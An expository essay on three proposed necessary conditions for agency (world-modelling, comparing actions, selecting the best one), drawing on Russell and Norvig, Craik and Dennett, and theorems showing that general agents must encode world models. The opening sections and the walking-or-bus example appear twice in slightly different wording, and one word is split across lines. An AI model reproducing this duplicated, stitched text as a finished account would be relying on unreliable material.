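# Necessary conditions for agency: modelling the world, comparing actions and choosing the best one

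## What the three conditions require

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* opens by defining an agent, in the most general sense, as a being with the capacity to act. This definition alone excludes very little, because things that enter into causal relations act on each other, as a river acts on its banks. Philosophers usually mean a being that acts intentionally, though some also recognise simpler agents that have no mental representations. A more specific question is what a system must do to count as choosing among actions rather than just producing one.

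*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) sets out three conditions for agency. An agent must be able to build a model of its world (the modelling condition), use that model to work out the likely consequences of alternative actions (the comparison condition), and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility (the selection condition). The paper argues that no purely quantum system can meet all three, but the conditions themselves don't mention quantum mechanics, and a reader can examine what they require without knowing any.

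### Walking or taking the bus

One example is a person deciding how to get to campus. The traveller checks the forecast and whether the buses are on time, then forms a simple model of what each choice would lead to. Walking gives exercise, but it may rain and the traveller's books may get wet. The bus is dry but may be late.

Adlam and colleagues put numbers on the walk. Rain has a probability of 0.8, getting wet is worth −10 and exercise is worth +5. So a walk in the rain is worth −5, a dry walk is worth +5, and the walk as a whole is worth

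$$(0.8 \times -5) + (0.2 \times 5) = -3.$$

The calculation gives no value for the bus. It assumes that the traveller cares only about exercise and staying dry, and a bus ride brings neither exercise nor a soaking, so the bus should be worth 0, which beats walking under the forecast used. With a rain probability of $p$, the walk is worth $5 - 10p$, so walking is better whenever rain is less likely than not. If the traveller cares about punctuality again, walking can be better even in bad weather. As an illustration, if the bus has a 0.4 chance of arriving late and lateness is also worth −10, the bus is worth −4.

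## What the three conditions require

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* opens by defining an agent, in the most general sense, as a being with the capacity to act. This definition excludes very little on its own, because things that enter into causal relations act on each other, as a river acts on its banks. Philosophers usually mean a being that acts intentionally, though some also recognise simpler agents that have no mental representations. A more specific question is what a system must do to count as choosing among actions rather than just producing one.

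In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) propose three necessary conditions for agency. An agent must be able to build a model of its world (the modelling condition). It must be able to use that model to work out the likely consequences of alternative actions (the comparison condition). And it must be able to reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility (the selection condition). They use these conditions to argue that no purely quantum system can meet all three. But the conditions don't mention quantum mechanics, and readers can examine what they require without knowing any.

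### Walking or taking the bus

Their example is a person deciding how to get to campus. The traveller checks the forecast and whether the buses are on time, and forms a simple picture of what each choice would lead to. Walking gives exercise, but it may rain and wet the traveller's books. The bus is dry but may be late.

Adlam and colleagues put numbers on the walk. Rain has a probability of 0.8, getting wet is worth −10 and exercise is worth +5. So a walk in the rain is worth −5, a dry walk is worth +5, and the walk as a whole is worth

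$$(0.8 \times -5) + (0.2 \times 5) = -3.$$

The calculation gives no value for the bus. It assumes that the traveller cares only about exercise and staying dry. A bus ride brings neither exercise nor a soaking, so it should be worth 0, which makes it the better choice here. With a rain probability of $p$, the walk is worth $5 - 10p$, so walking is better whenever $p$ is below 0.5. If the traveller also cares about punctuality, walking can be better even in bad weather. Suppose, for illustration, that lateness is worth −10 and the bus has a 0.4 probability of being late. The bus is then worth −4, and walking becomes the better choice.

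The general rule behind this arithmetic is expected utility. For each candidate action $A_i$, the agent considers the outcomes $O_j$ that might follow. It multiplies the probability of each outcome given that action, $p_j^i$, by its utility, $U_j^i$, which is a number for how much the agent wants or dislikes that outcome. Then it adds up the results:

$$E_i = \sum_j p_j^i U_j^i$$

The agent performs the action with the largest $E_i$.

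The traveller meets the modelling condition by reading the forecast and forming a picture of the weather, the buses and themselves. Adlam and colleagues define a world-model as an internal representation of the external world that includes one's own place in it. The traveller needs to be included because they have to predict what will happen to their own books. They meet the comparison condition by imagining the walk and the ride separately and attaching probabilities and utilities to what follows from each. This is deliberation, and on Adlam and colleagues' account the agent makes a new copy of its world-model for every action it considers. The traveller meets the selection condition by getting on the bus because it came out ahead. Someone who worked out both totals correctly but was incapable of acting on them would meet the first two conditions and still not be an agent in this sense.

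The three conditions do not determine the agent's utilities. Adlam and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed set of values and place no restriction on what those values are. A traveller who enjoys getting wet should walk, even when using the same forecast and the same model.

Adlam and colleagues call the formula an unrealistic idealisation and claim only that it captures the approximate form of many important decisions. For the quantum argument, they simplify further by assuming that the agent is certain of each action's outcome, so the sum has only one term. This makes things easier for a would-be quantum agent, because a traveller unsure of the weather has to model the walk twice, once with rain and once without.

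### Necessary conditions, and choosing well most of the time

The three conditions are necessary for agency in the sense Adlam and colleagues have in mind, but they may not be sufficient, just as a square must have four sides but not every four-sided shape is a square. Adlam and colleagues use the conditions to argue that some kinds of system *cannot* be agents, and for that it is enough that the conditions are necessary. Meeting them isn't enough to show that a crow or a robot *is* an agent, because a critic could require something more. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for example, thought that persons differ from other agents in that they reflect on their own motives and care which of them they act on. A machine that plans routes could satisfy all three conditions without doing this. It is still useful to have a name for whatever meets all three, and "agent in the strict sense" will do,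 as long as using it isn't mistaken for an answer to that critic.

The selection condition requires the ability to reliably carry out the best action, but Adlam and colleagues say explicitly that this does not guarantee doing so every time. Real people are not perfectly rational, and a traveller who works out one morning that the bus is better but walks anyway is still an agent.

An agent can meet the selection condition even if bad luck spoils the outcome. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagine a pedestrian who sees an old friend across the street, finds no traffic nearby, starts to cross, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was still the right decision, because the pedestrian could not have foreseen the door. "Best" in the selection condition likewise means best in expectation,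 given what the agent can know.

The condition doesn't specify how reliable the agent must be, but it must require more than chance, since tossing a coin finds the better of two actions half the time. Reliability doesn't require determinism. Adlam and colleagues leave open whether the environment or the agent's own procedure contains genuinely chancy events. They allow, for instance, an agent that picks actions at random with probabilities proportional to their expected utilities. They rule out only modelling and selection that are entirely random, which would be useless to the agent. The account is therefore neutral between libertarians, who think free will requires that determinism be false, and compatibilists, who think it doesn't.

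I

n practice that allowance puts some strain on the word "reliably". An agent that chose in this way between actions worth 6 and 5 would pick the better one six times in eleven, hardly an improvement on the coin. Perhaps this is harmless, since each slip costs only one unit, and with actions worth 10 and 1 the same agent would get it right ten times in eleven. But it does suggest reading the condition so that reliability matters more when more is at stake.

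### From reflexes to utilities

Adlam and colleagues place their notion of agency among others by using a classification from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who sort agents by their internal workings. They define an agent broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Even a clock qualifies, as a degenerate case that perceives nothing. Russell and Norvig accept this because they intend the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents.

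A later edition of the chapter, also called *Intelligent Agents*, uses an automated taxi to illustrate four designs. A simple reflex agent, such as a thermostat, applies fixed rules to what it currently perceives. For example, the taxi brakes if the car in front is braking. This goes wrong when the current view leaves out something relevant. With some older cars, the taxi can't tell from a single video frame whether the red lights ahead are brake lights or ordinary tail lights, so it either brakes continually for no reason or never brakes.

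A model-based reflex agent keeps track of what it can't currently see. To detect brake lights coming on, it only needs to remember the previous video frame. More generally, it needs to know how the world changes by itself and how its own actions change it. This knowledge is at least a modest world-model, so the design can meet the modelling condition. But the agent still picks its action by matching a rule to its picture of the present, without working out what would happen if it did something else, such as turning left.

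Goal-based agents are the first type to meet the comparison condition, because they use their model to find a series of actions that achieves a goal. A goal-based taxi chooses which way to turn at a junction according to where the passenger wants to go. If it starts to rain, the taxi can revise its estimate of how well its brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour changes, whereas a designer would have to rewrite many of a reflex taxi's rules. But a goal alone can't rank the routes that achieve it, some of which are quicker, safer or cheaper than others.

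Utility-based agents can rank them, because they score outcomes instead of sorting them into successes and failures. They can trade speed against safety, and they can weigh the chance of success against the importance of what they are after. Then they choose the action with the highest expected utility. This is the first rung at which all three conditions hold together, and Adlam and colleagues name it as the closest match to their own conception. (Russell and Norvig also describe learning agents, which Adlam and colleagues set aside.)

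However, the step from goals to utilities is arguably smaller than the step from following rules about the present to making choices based on predicted futures. If every outcome that achieves the goal has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, a goal-based agent that knows what its actions will do already maximises expected utility in a crude way.

The three conditions concern how a system arrives at its actions, not which actions it takes. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation or history. "Take the bus if rain is more likely than not" is a policy, and a traveller can follow it without modelling anything. The vacuum cleaner in *Intelligent Agents*, whose world has two squares, follows one rule: if the current square is dirty, clean it; otherwise move to the other square. Suppose it earns a point for each clean square at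 each of 1,000 time steps, clean squares stay clean, and movement carries no penalty. Then no other policy has a higher expected score. The machine is perfectly rational by Russell and Norvig's standard, yet it contains no world-model and no utilities. They hold that any rational agent must behave *as if* it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, whereas the three conditions require a system to actually model the world, compare actions and choose the best one.

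### Why so strict a notion

The conditions exclude a machine that always does the best thing but admit people, who often don't. This may seem odd, but Adlam and colleagues want to describe the kind of agency that people exercise in everyday deliberation, not the broad sense in which a thermostat or a cell is agent-like. They point out that quantum theories of mind and free will also aim to capture this kind of agency, so testing those theories against a looser notion would not show whether they succeed. They do not claim that theirs is the single correct notion of agency, and they allow that different fields may need different ones.

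The three conditions are demanding, but they are also described as minimal. The description is fair in the sense that they don't require consciousness, language or a living body, so artificial systems can in principle meet them.

Adlam and colleagues cite support of uneven strength from several disciplines. In philosophy, they mention Frankfurt on reflection about one's motives, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on recognising and responding to reasons, and Robert Kane on weighing alternatives. Considering what one might do is central to these accounts, but it is less obvious that any of them requires the agent to maximise expected utility, since one can respond to reasons and settle for an option that is good enough. From psychology, they cite experiments in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had alternative actions that led to different outcomes, and evidence that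 ties this sense to a brain region involved in selecting among competing actions. These findings fit the account, but they concern when people *feel* like agents, and a creature could presumably be an agent without that feeling or have the feeling mistakenly.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that thinking consists in trying out actions on an internal model is much older than the 2025 paper. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed it in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) as a hypothesis about how the brain works. He divided reasoning into three processes: translating external events into symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the results back into events. This lets an engineer find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building one bridge after another to test.

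Craik used "model" to mean a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, so that it works in the same way in the respects that matter. It needn't look like the original. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, used pulleys on levers to combine oscillations of different frequencies into a result that closely followed the water level at a given place. Craik added that every model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it models. Modelling alone also leaves a system far from agency, since a device like the tide predictor has no actions to choose between.

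Craik's organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality *and of its own possible actions*, so it can try out alternatives, conclude which is best, and react to situations before they arise. This description more or less includes all three conditions, but Craik doesn't make them a test of agency. He was explaining what thought is useful for, and he described the evidence from the nervous system as scanty.

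The philosopher Daniel Dennett places the idea in evolution in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), which describes a tower of four kinds of creature. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures also try out actions during their lives and repeat those that work, which helps them only if an early mistake doesn't kill them. Popperian creatures test their options internally before trying any of them, which, in a phrase Dennett quotes from Karl Popper, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead." Gregorian creatures, at the top, also use tools from their culture, above all words, in this internal testing.

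The Popperian floor is the one that resembles the comparison condition, though the match is looser than with Craik. Popperian creatures weed out the truly stupid options but don't have to find the best of the rest, so they could fall short of the selection condition. The floors also need not exclude each other. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) recasts Dennett's classes as nested, so an animal that learns by trial and error is still a Darwinian creature. By the same reasoning, an animal that can test actions internally may often act from trained habit and still meet conditions that require only the ability.

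Dennett argued that the inner testing ground must contain a great deal of information about the world and its regularities. Otherwise, the actions that passed its tests would be no more likely to succeed than the ones that failed. But he also held that it can't be a replica of the world, which would require, for example, a hot stove inside the head.

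## When success requires a model of the world

The vacuum cleaner with two squares acts as well as possible without a world-model, because one rule covers every situation it can face. It is less clear whether a system in a richer environment could do the same. If it could, a critic could reasonably ask why agency should depend on modelling at all. Several recent theorems show that some kinds of success require information about how the world responds to actions, but they show much less about what happens inside the successful system.

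### The lookup table

The simplest way to act without a world-model is to store every answer in advance in a lookup table, which pairs each situation the system might meet with an action. The system finds the entry that matches its situation and carries out the action listed there, without predicting anything.

Such tables grow very quickly. If a situation consists of 30 yes-or-no features (whether it is raining, whether the bus is late, whether there is a laptop in the bag), there are $2^{30}$ possible situations, so a table for a single goal needs about 1.07 billion entries. Each additional feature doubles the number of entries. With 300 features, the table needs about $2 \times 10^{90}$ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

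Adlam and colleagues use this growth to defend the modelling condition. Suppose a function $f$ takes a description $I$ of the environment and always returns the action that maximises some measure $Q$, such as overall utility. In a complex setting, $f$ can't simply list the best action for each $I$. So, they argue, it must encode how $Q$ depends on the action and on the features of $I$, for example that rain makes walking worse and delays make the bus worse. For every $I$, it must in effect contain a mapping $g_I$ from each possible action to the resulting value of $Q$. That amounts to predicting each action's outcome, so $f$ contains a world-model.

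They are right about the size of the table, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A rule can be far shorter than a table and still predict nothing, like the traveller's rule of taking the bus whenever rain is more likely than not. But such a rule is brittle. If the traveller starts to care about punctuality, the threshold changes, and the traveller can't work out the new one from the rule.

Adlam and colleagues have a second argument that fits this weakness better. In an unfamiliar situation or with a new goal, a system with a table can only interpolate from its existing entries. This works when the environment is smooth and fails when features interact in ways that aren't obvious. For example, if the table pairs rain with taking an umbrella and lists wind as harmless, a system that interpolates will take an umbrella into a rainstorm with high wind, where the umbrella will turn inside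 out. A system that models wind and umbrellas could predict this the first time. But Adlam and colleagues accept that, for ordinary classical systems, the difference is one of degree, since a system that models its environment also relies on similarities to past cases. Their argument therefore shows that a world-model is very useful for coping with novelty, but not that it is indispensable, and they rely on theorems for that stronger claim.

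### The good regulator

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), published a paper called *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. The paper's theorem seemed to settle whether success requires a model of the world. If the title were right in the ordinary sense of "model", any successful regulator would meet at least part of the modelling condition.

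Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem establishes something much weaker. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment (roughly, how unpredictable the environment's state is) must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this mapping from states to actions as a model of the system. But the mapping may assign the same action to every state. If a greenhouse's temperature varies least when its vent stays half open, a brick that wedges the vent in that position is an ideal regulator and, on this interpretation, a model of the greenhouse.

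Standard control theory has a related gap. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that classical results show a system *can* behave optimally by using a world-model, but not that it *must* use one. A proof of necessity has to rule out systems like the brick, which succeed by always doing the same thing. The recent theorems do this by requiring success across many environments or goals, since no single fixed action does well in all of them.

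### Succeeding when the environment changes

A thermostat can't cope with much change. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat then chills the room, because each drop in temperature triggers more cooling. A device that kept the room comfortable through this and many other rewirings would have to track which mechanism does what.

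Richens and Everitt (2024) turn this idea into a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. The rewirings are interventions, which set a variable from outside and leave the other causal mechanisms unchanged. The agent knows which intervention has been made and responds with a policy. Its regret is how much less expected utility this policy gives than the best policy for the altered environment.

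Levine illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden yes-or-no variable decides which treatment works, and the agent's score depends on curing the patient. An experimenter sets the variable to "yes" with probability $\alpha$, tells the agent $\alpha$, and observes which treatment it prescribes as $\alpha$ rises. An optimal agent switches treatments at the $\alpha$ where their expected utilities cross. The experimenter knows the utilities, so the switch point gives an equation for the agent's implicit estimates of the treatments' effects.

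To put some numbers on this, suppose treatment A works only when the variable is "yes", and then cures a fraction $a$ of patients. Treatment B works only when it is "no", and then cures a fraction $b$. The expected utilities are $\alpha a$ and $(1-\alpha)b$, which cross at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If the agent switches from B to A at 0.4, it is treating A as one and a half times as effective as B. Another intervention can reveal the actual values behind this ratio. The experimenter fixes the variable at "no", sets the rate at which A works, and gradually raises it. The agent should switch to A when that rate passes $b$. If it switches at 0.6, the experimenter can infer from its prescriptions alone that $b$ is 0.6 and $a$ is 0.9.

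The general proof repeats this method, mixing interventions in pairs, finding the mixture at which the best action changes, and solving for one probability at a time. If the agent has no regret, this recovers which variables directly cause which others and the joint probability distribution over everything that affects the utility. If the agent has a regret of up to $\delta$, the recovered model is approximate and may omit weak causal links. For small $\delta$, its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under these interventions.

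The theorem has exceptions only in finely tuned environments. For example, a variable might change how widely outcomes spread without changing their average. The best action is then the same whatever the variable's value, so the agent's behaviour carries no information about it.

A more serious limit is that the agent makes a single decision, which can't influence the environment variables that determine its score. This describes the choice between walking and taking the bus, since walking doesn't change the weather, but not a task in which one action sets up the next. The agent also has to do well under every mixture of a very large set of interventions, including ones that hide some of its inputs, and probably no actual traveller would.

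Real agents also usually have to find out for themselves that something has changed. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that can rely only on their own history. For example, a junction may look the same on weekdays and Sundays, although the bus leaves from the left on weekdays and from the right on Sundays. A traveller whose memory is in the same state on both kinds of day will turn the same way, and so will sometimes miss the bus. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both environments must have different memory contents in each when it reaches such a junction.

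They also calculate how much the memory contents must differ. They divide the agent's shortfall from the best possible performance by what is at stake at the junction, allowing for discounting and the chance of getting there. If the result is 0.1 in each environment, the two distributions of memory states must be at least 0.8 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. This difference does not amount to a world-model, since a traveller can remember that it is Sunday without knowing how buses work. To recover the environment's dynamics from memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is good enough to predict how well the agent could do on a range of one-step test goals.

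### Succeeding at many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and change the goal. They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with transition probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, which doesn't depend on earlier events or change over time. Every state can be reached from every other. The agent observes the state fully, and its policy is deterministic and takes in the history so far and the current goal. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works or how it learned. Richens and colleagues define a world-model as a set of estimates of the transition probabilities with a known limit on their error.

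The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of such sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. Some goals offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. An agent has a maximum failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. If the best policy achieves a goal half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

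The extraction procedure uses either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely a stiff door is to open when a robot pushes it. The robot can meet its goal in two ways. It can raise its left arm, then push the door 25 times and have it open *at most* $k$ times, or it can raise its right arm, then push the door 25 times and have it open *more than* $k$ times. The arm only shows which bet the robot has taken. When $k$ is small, a competent robot raises its right arm. As $k$ increases, "at most $k$" becomes the better bet, and at some point the robot switches to its left arm.

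An optimal robot changes arms near the median number of openings. If the door opens half the time, the chance of at most 11 openings in 25 is about 0.345, the chance of at most 12 is exactly 0.5, and the chance of at most 13 is about 0.655. The robot therefore starts raising its left arm at $k = 12$ or $k = 13$. Dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52 for the door's chance of opening. The experimenter needs only the robot's first move for each value of $k$ and doesn't have to watch it push the door. A less competent robot might change arms too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off the change can be.

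Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. Write $p$ for the true value of one of these transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate of it is wrong by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Here $n$ is the goal depth, not the number of attempts. Each attempt takes two sub-goals (push the door, then get the specified result) and the arm adds one more, so 25 attempts make a depth of 51. For a transition probability of 0.5 and an agent that always matches the best policy, the error bound is $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$. With 100 attempts, the depth is 201 and the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/200} = 0.05$, so halving the bound takes four times as many attempts.

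Even a poor agent has to carry a lot of information if it pursues deep enough goals. With $\delta = 0.75$, the bound at depth 51 rises to 0.2, but at depth 201 it falls back to 0.1. For rare events, though, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If the door opens only 1% of the time, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, so the robot needn't distinguish this door from one that never opens.

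The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to depth $n$, but the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals like the ones about the door. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that is good at just these goals must already contain the information.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and queried them with goals of various depths.

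| Steps of experience | Average error, depth 10 | Average error, depth 50 | Average error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, and it may have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned. Ten thousand random steps allow about 100 tries of each action in each state, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives a typical error of about 0.03, close to the lowest figures in the table.

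However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each had learned an explicit model of the transitions and planned with it. The extraction procedure had no access to that model, so this is a fair test of the procedure. Model-free agents act from stored values or habits without predicting consequences, and only the proof, not this test, supports the claim that they have a world-model too.

### Agents with only immediate goals

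The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals all concern the next step. Richens and colleagues show that nobody can extract any information about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal, so a better proof couldn't remove this exception.

If every action in an environment has the same effects, then all actions are equally good for any immediate goal, and every policy is optimal. This is true whatever the transition probabilities are, so someone who sees only the policy can't rule out any value from 0 to 1 for the probability of a given transition. More generally, an agent with immediate goals needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is.

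This exempts some ordinary decisions, such as a traveller's single choice between walking and taking the bus. Making that choice well shows very little about what the traveller knows. Nayebi connects the exception to the problem with the good regulator theorem, because a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control but fails when a task needs several coordinated steps. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers single decisions, but only because it requires the agent to make them well in many altered environments.

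Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose the state of the world includes both rain and wet pavement. An agent that knew the probability of every combination of the two after each of its actions could achieve any goal in that environment as well as possible, without knowing whether rain wets the pavement or wet pavement brings rain. If someone wet the pavement with a hose, the agent would need to know which causes which to predict whether rain would follow.

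### Random policies, hidden states and simpler goals

The 2025 theorem assumes a deterministic policy and a fully visible environment, so it leaves open whether an agent could do without a world-model by acting at random or by operating where it can't fully see the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) rules out both possibilities, although one of them only in a rather technical sense.

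Randomness helps an agent to a limited extent. In the door bets, a robot that picks its arm by tossing a coin succeeds half the time overall, provided it pushes the door as required. That is always at least half the success rate of the best policy, yet the robot's choices carry no information about the door. Cifuentes therefore has to assume a failure rate below one half. The extraction then still works, but the guarantee is looser. For a transition probability of 0.5 and no failures, the bound is about 0.18 after 25 attempts, compared with 0.1 for a deterministic agent, and about 0.07 after 100 attempts, compared with 0.05.

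The result for hidden states holds even when all states look alike and the agent can never tell where it is. This is possible because the door goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually return to the door as often as it needs to, so its only real decision is which arm to raise at the start. Its policy must reflect how often the door opens if it is to choose the right arm for every $k$.

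Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and notes that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without any information about the transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The theorem is correct as stated, but because its goals can depend on facts the agent has no way of checking, it gives little reason to think that creatures with limited senses need a model of what they can't sense.

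Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be less general. The original either-or goals cover a huge number of sequences, because a door can open 12 times out of 25 in many different orders. A choice between two streaks is enough. For example, the robot can bet that the door will open at the first push, or that it will stay shut for the first $s$ pushes. If the door opens a quarter of the time, an optimal robot bets on the shut streak up to $s = 4$, where the streak's probability is about 0.32, and on the single opening from $s = 5$, where the streak's probability falls to about 0.24. From this switch alone, an experimenter can work out that the door opens between 24.5% and 27.6% of the time. Longer streaks narrow the range, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$, which is faster than the general bound above.

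Nayebi relaxes a different assumption by requiring the agent's failure rate to be low only on average, rather than on *every* goal. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25. An agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate must choose the worse side exactly 15% of the time. Good average performance on bets like this shows that the agent can usually tell which side is better, whereas performance on bets with nearly equal chances shows almost nothing. So what an agent has to know depends on the goals it is tested on, and it needn't distinguish between possibilities that are irrelevant to them. A claim that some animal or machine "must have a world-model" is incomplete unless it specifies what the animal or machine has to be good at.

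### From behaviour to inner structure

Richens and Everitt, Richens and colleagues, and Cifuentes all start from a successful policy and show how someone other than the agent can compute a model from it. Richens and colleagues say clearly that they have shown that a policy encodes a world-model, not that the agent uses one for planning or anything else. Levine adds the same caveat to the 2024 theorem, which leaves open whether or how the agent represents the model. Adlam and colleagues go further than the 2025 theorem supports when they take it to indicate that a neural network trained on a structured environment must in effect be "employing a causal world-model". The theorem doesn't show that the network uses such a model, and it doesn't cover causal relations between features of the same state, like rain and wet pavement.

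A device could be optimal on all the diagnostic goals by using a lookup table, without storing or calculating any transition probabilities. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has about 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts, each combination requires about 25 bets, or about 50,000 in all. The table would store the right opening move for each bet. It would also store the best move for each pair of current state and destination, which adds 400 entries, so that the device could get back to the state under test. The extraction procedure would still recover every transition probability to within 0.1.

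The table contains information about the environment without containing anything that predicts what an action will do, just as a shop's list of prices with and without tax determines the tax rate even if the rate isn't on the list. The table is also small, because it covers only the goals the proof uses, so Adlam and colleagues' argument about size doesn't count against it. Their argument does count against a table that covers *every* goal up to depth 51, because the number of such goals is astronomically large.

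An agent with a good world-model can also fail the test. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may know its environment well but plan badly, in which case its policy will reflect less than it knows. Someone would have to examine the agent's internal workings to find out whether this had happened.

The results about memory don't get us closer to those workings, even though Yamin and colleagues and Nayebi both draw conclusions about an agent's internal state. Their theorems exclude agents that forget what they need, but not a big enough table that lists an action for every complete history. The table's "memory" is a record of everything that has happened, so it differs whenever the histories do.

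The philosopher Ned Block used a similar device against behavioural tests of intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn it finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and prints the next line. It could pass as an intelligent speaker until the conversation exceeded that length, but Block held that any intelligence on display belonged to the programmers who compiled the list. If he is right, no amount of successful behaviour guarantees intelligence, because how the system produces the behaviour also matters. The same reasoning applies to the modelling condition, which requires the agent itself to be able to build a model.

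Nobody could build Block's machine, but the objection only needs it to be possible in principle. Its impracticality does make lookup tables a poor explanation of the success of anything real. A crow or a neural network has limited storage and experience, so if it does well across a wide range of unfamiliar goals, it is probably exploiting some structure in its environment. It could still be doing so through compact rules that work without predicting consequences, and the theorems don't establish how common such rules are.

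The mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a web page on the question, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" because researchers have yet to define both terms. One candidate for an agent-like architecture is a system that has a world-model and a goal, and searches possible outputs for one that the model predicts will achieve the goal. This is close to the strict sense of agency, except that the output need not be the best one.

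Garrabrant didn't regard a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because perhaps only something with an agent-like architecture could fill in a table that behaves like an agent. A program that prints every possible table doesn't refute the conjecture, since someone would still have to pick out the right one. So Garrabrant's longer version allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to the observer's attention. The table for the 20-state environment fits this version well, because whoever wrote down the 50,000 opening moves had to know how the environment behaves.

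The wider version may well be true, but it helps Adlam and colleagues less than it seems to. The digger wasp *Sphex* responds to the same stimulus with the same routine. Garrabrant was inclined to count evolution as an agent-like architecture, in which case the wasp's behaviour has one in its history, although the wasp itself may only be following rules. The modelling condition applies to the wasp itself, so if evolution did the modelling instead, the wasp fails the condition, however well its routine works.

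## Comparing actions in separate models

A system that meets the modelling condition can predict what follows from an action. To meet the comparison condition, it must also make predictions for two or more actions and keep them separate. This is mostly easy on an ordinary computer. The harder parts are deciding what each model should leave unchanged and accounting for the agent being part of the world it models.

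### Deliberation step by step

The traveller deciding between walking and taking the bus leaves their model of the morning unchanged and makes a copy of it for each action. In one copy, they set their action to walking, simulate the morning until they reach campus, and score the result at −3. In the other, they do the same for taking the bus and score the result at 0. They record each score next to its action.

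```
results = empty list
for each action A:
    model = copy of current_state
    set own action in model to A
    outcomes = run model forward
    score = sum of probability × utility over outcomes
    add (A, score) to results
```

Picking the best entry and acting on it falls under the selection condition.

For a single decision, the loop runs once per action. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, because each action leads to a new situation with its own available actions. With $b$ actions at every step, there are $b^d$ sequences of $d$ steps. Over ten steps, two actions per step give 1,024 sequences, and five give nearly 9.8 million. If each action can also turn out in two ways, two actions per step lead to $4^{10}$ possible futures over ten steps, or about a million.

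The agent can avoid storing a million copies at once by following one sequence to the end, backing up a step, and trying the next action from there. It then stores only one state per step, plus the starting state, so a ten-step search needs eleven states. It still has to take the time to work through every sequence.

### Does deliberation always involve copying?

Adlam and colleagues describe the copying of the world-model as perhaps their most important assumption. They argue that a computer copies stored information each time it uses that information, even though it may seem not to. In their example, a register holds the population of California, and someone uses it to estimate the state's energy consumption, banana consumption and greenhouse gas emissions. Each calculation copies the number and transforms the copy, leaving the register unchanged. People don't notice the copying because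 an ordinary number is so easy to copy. But a calculation on an unknown quantum state uses up the state, and reversing the calculation to recover the state erases the answer.

They find the same hidden copying in neural networks. When one node feeds several nodes in the next layer, the network in effect copies its value for each of them. They also mention that the brain sends a copy of a motor command to other regions as a record of the intended movement. That example is weaker support, because the brain has already finished deliberating when it copies the command.

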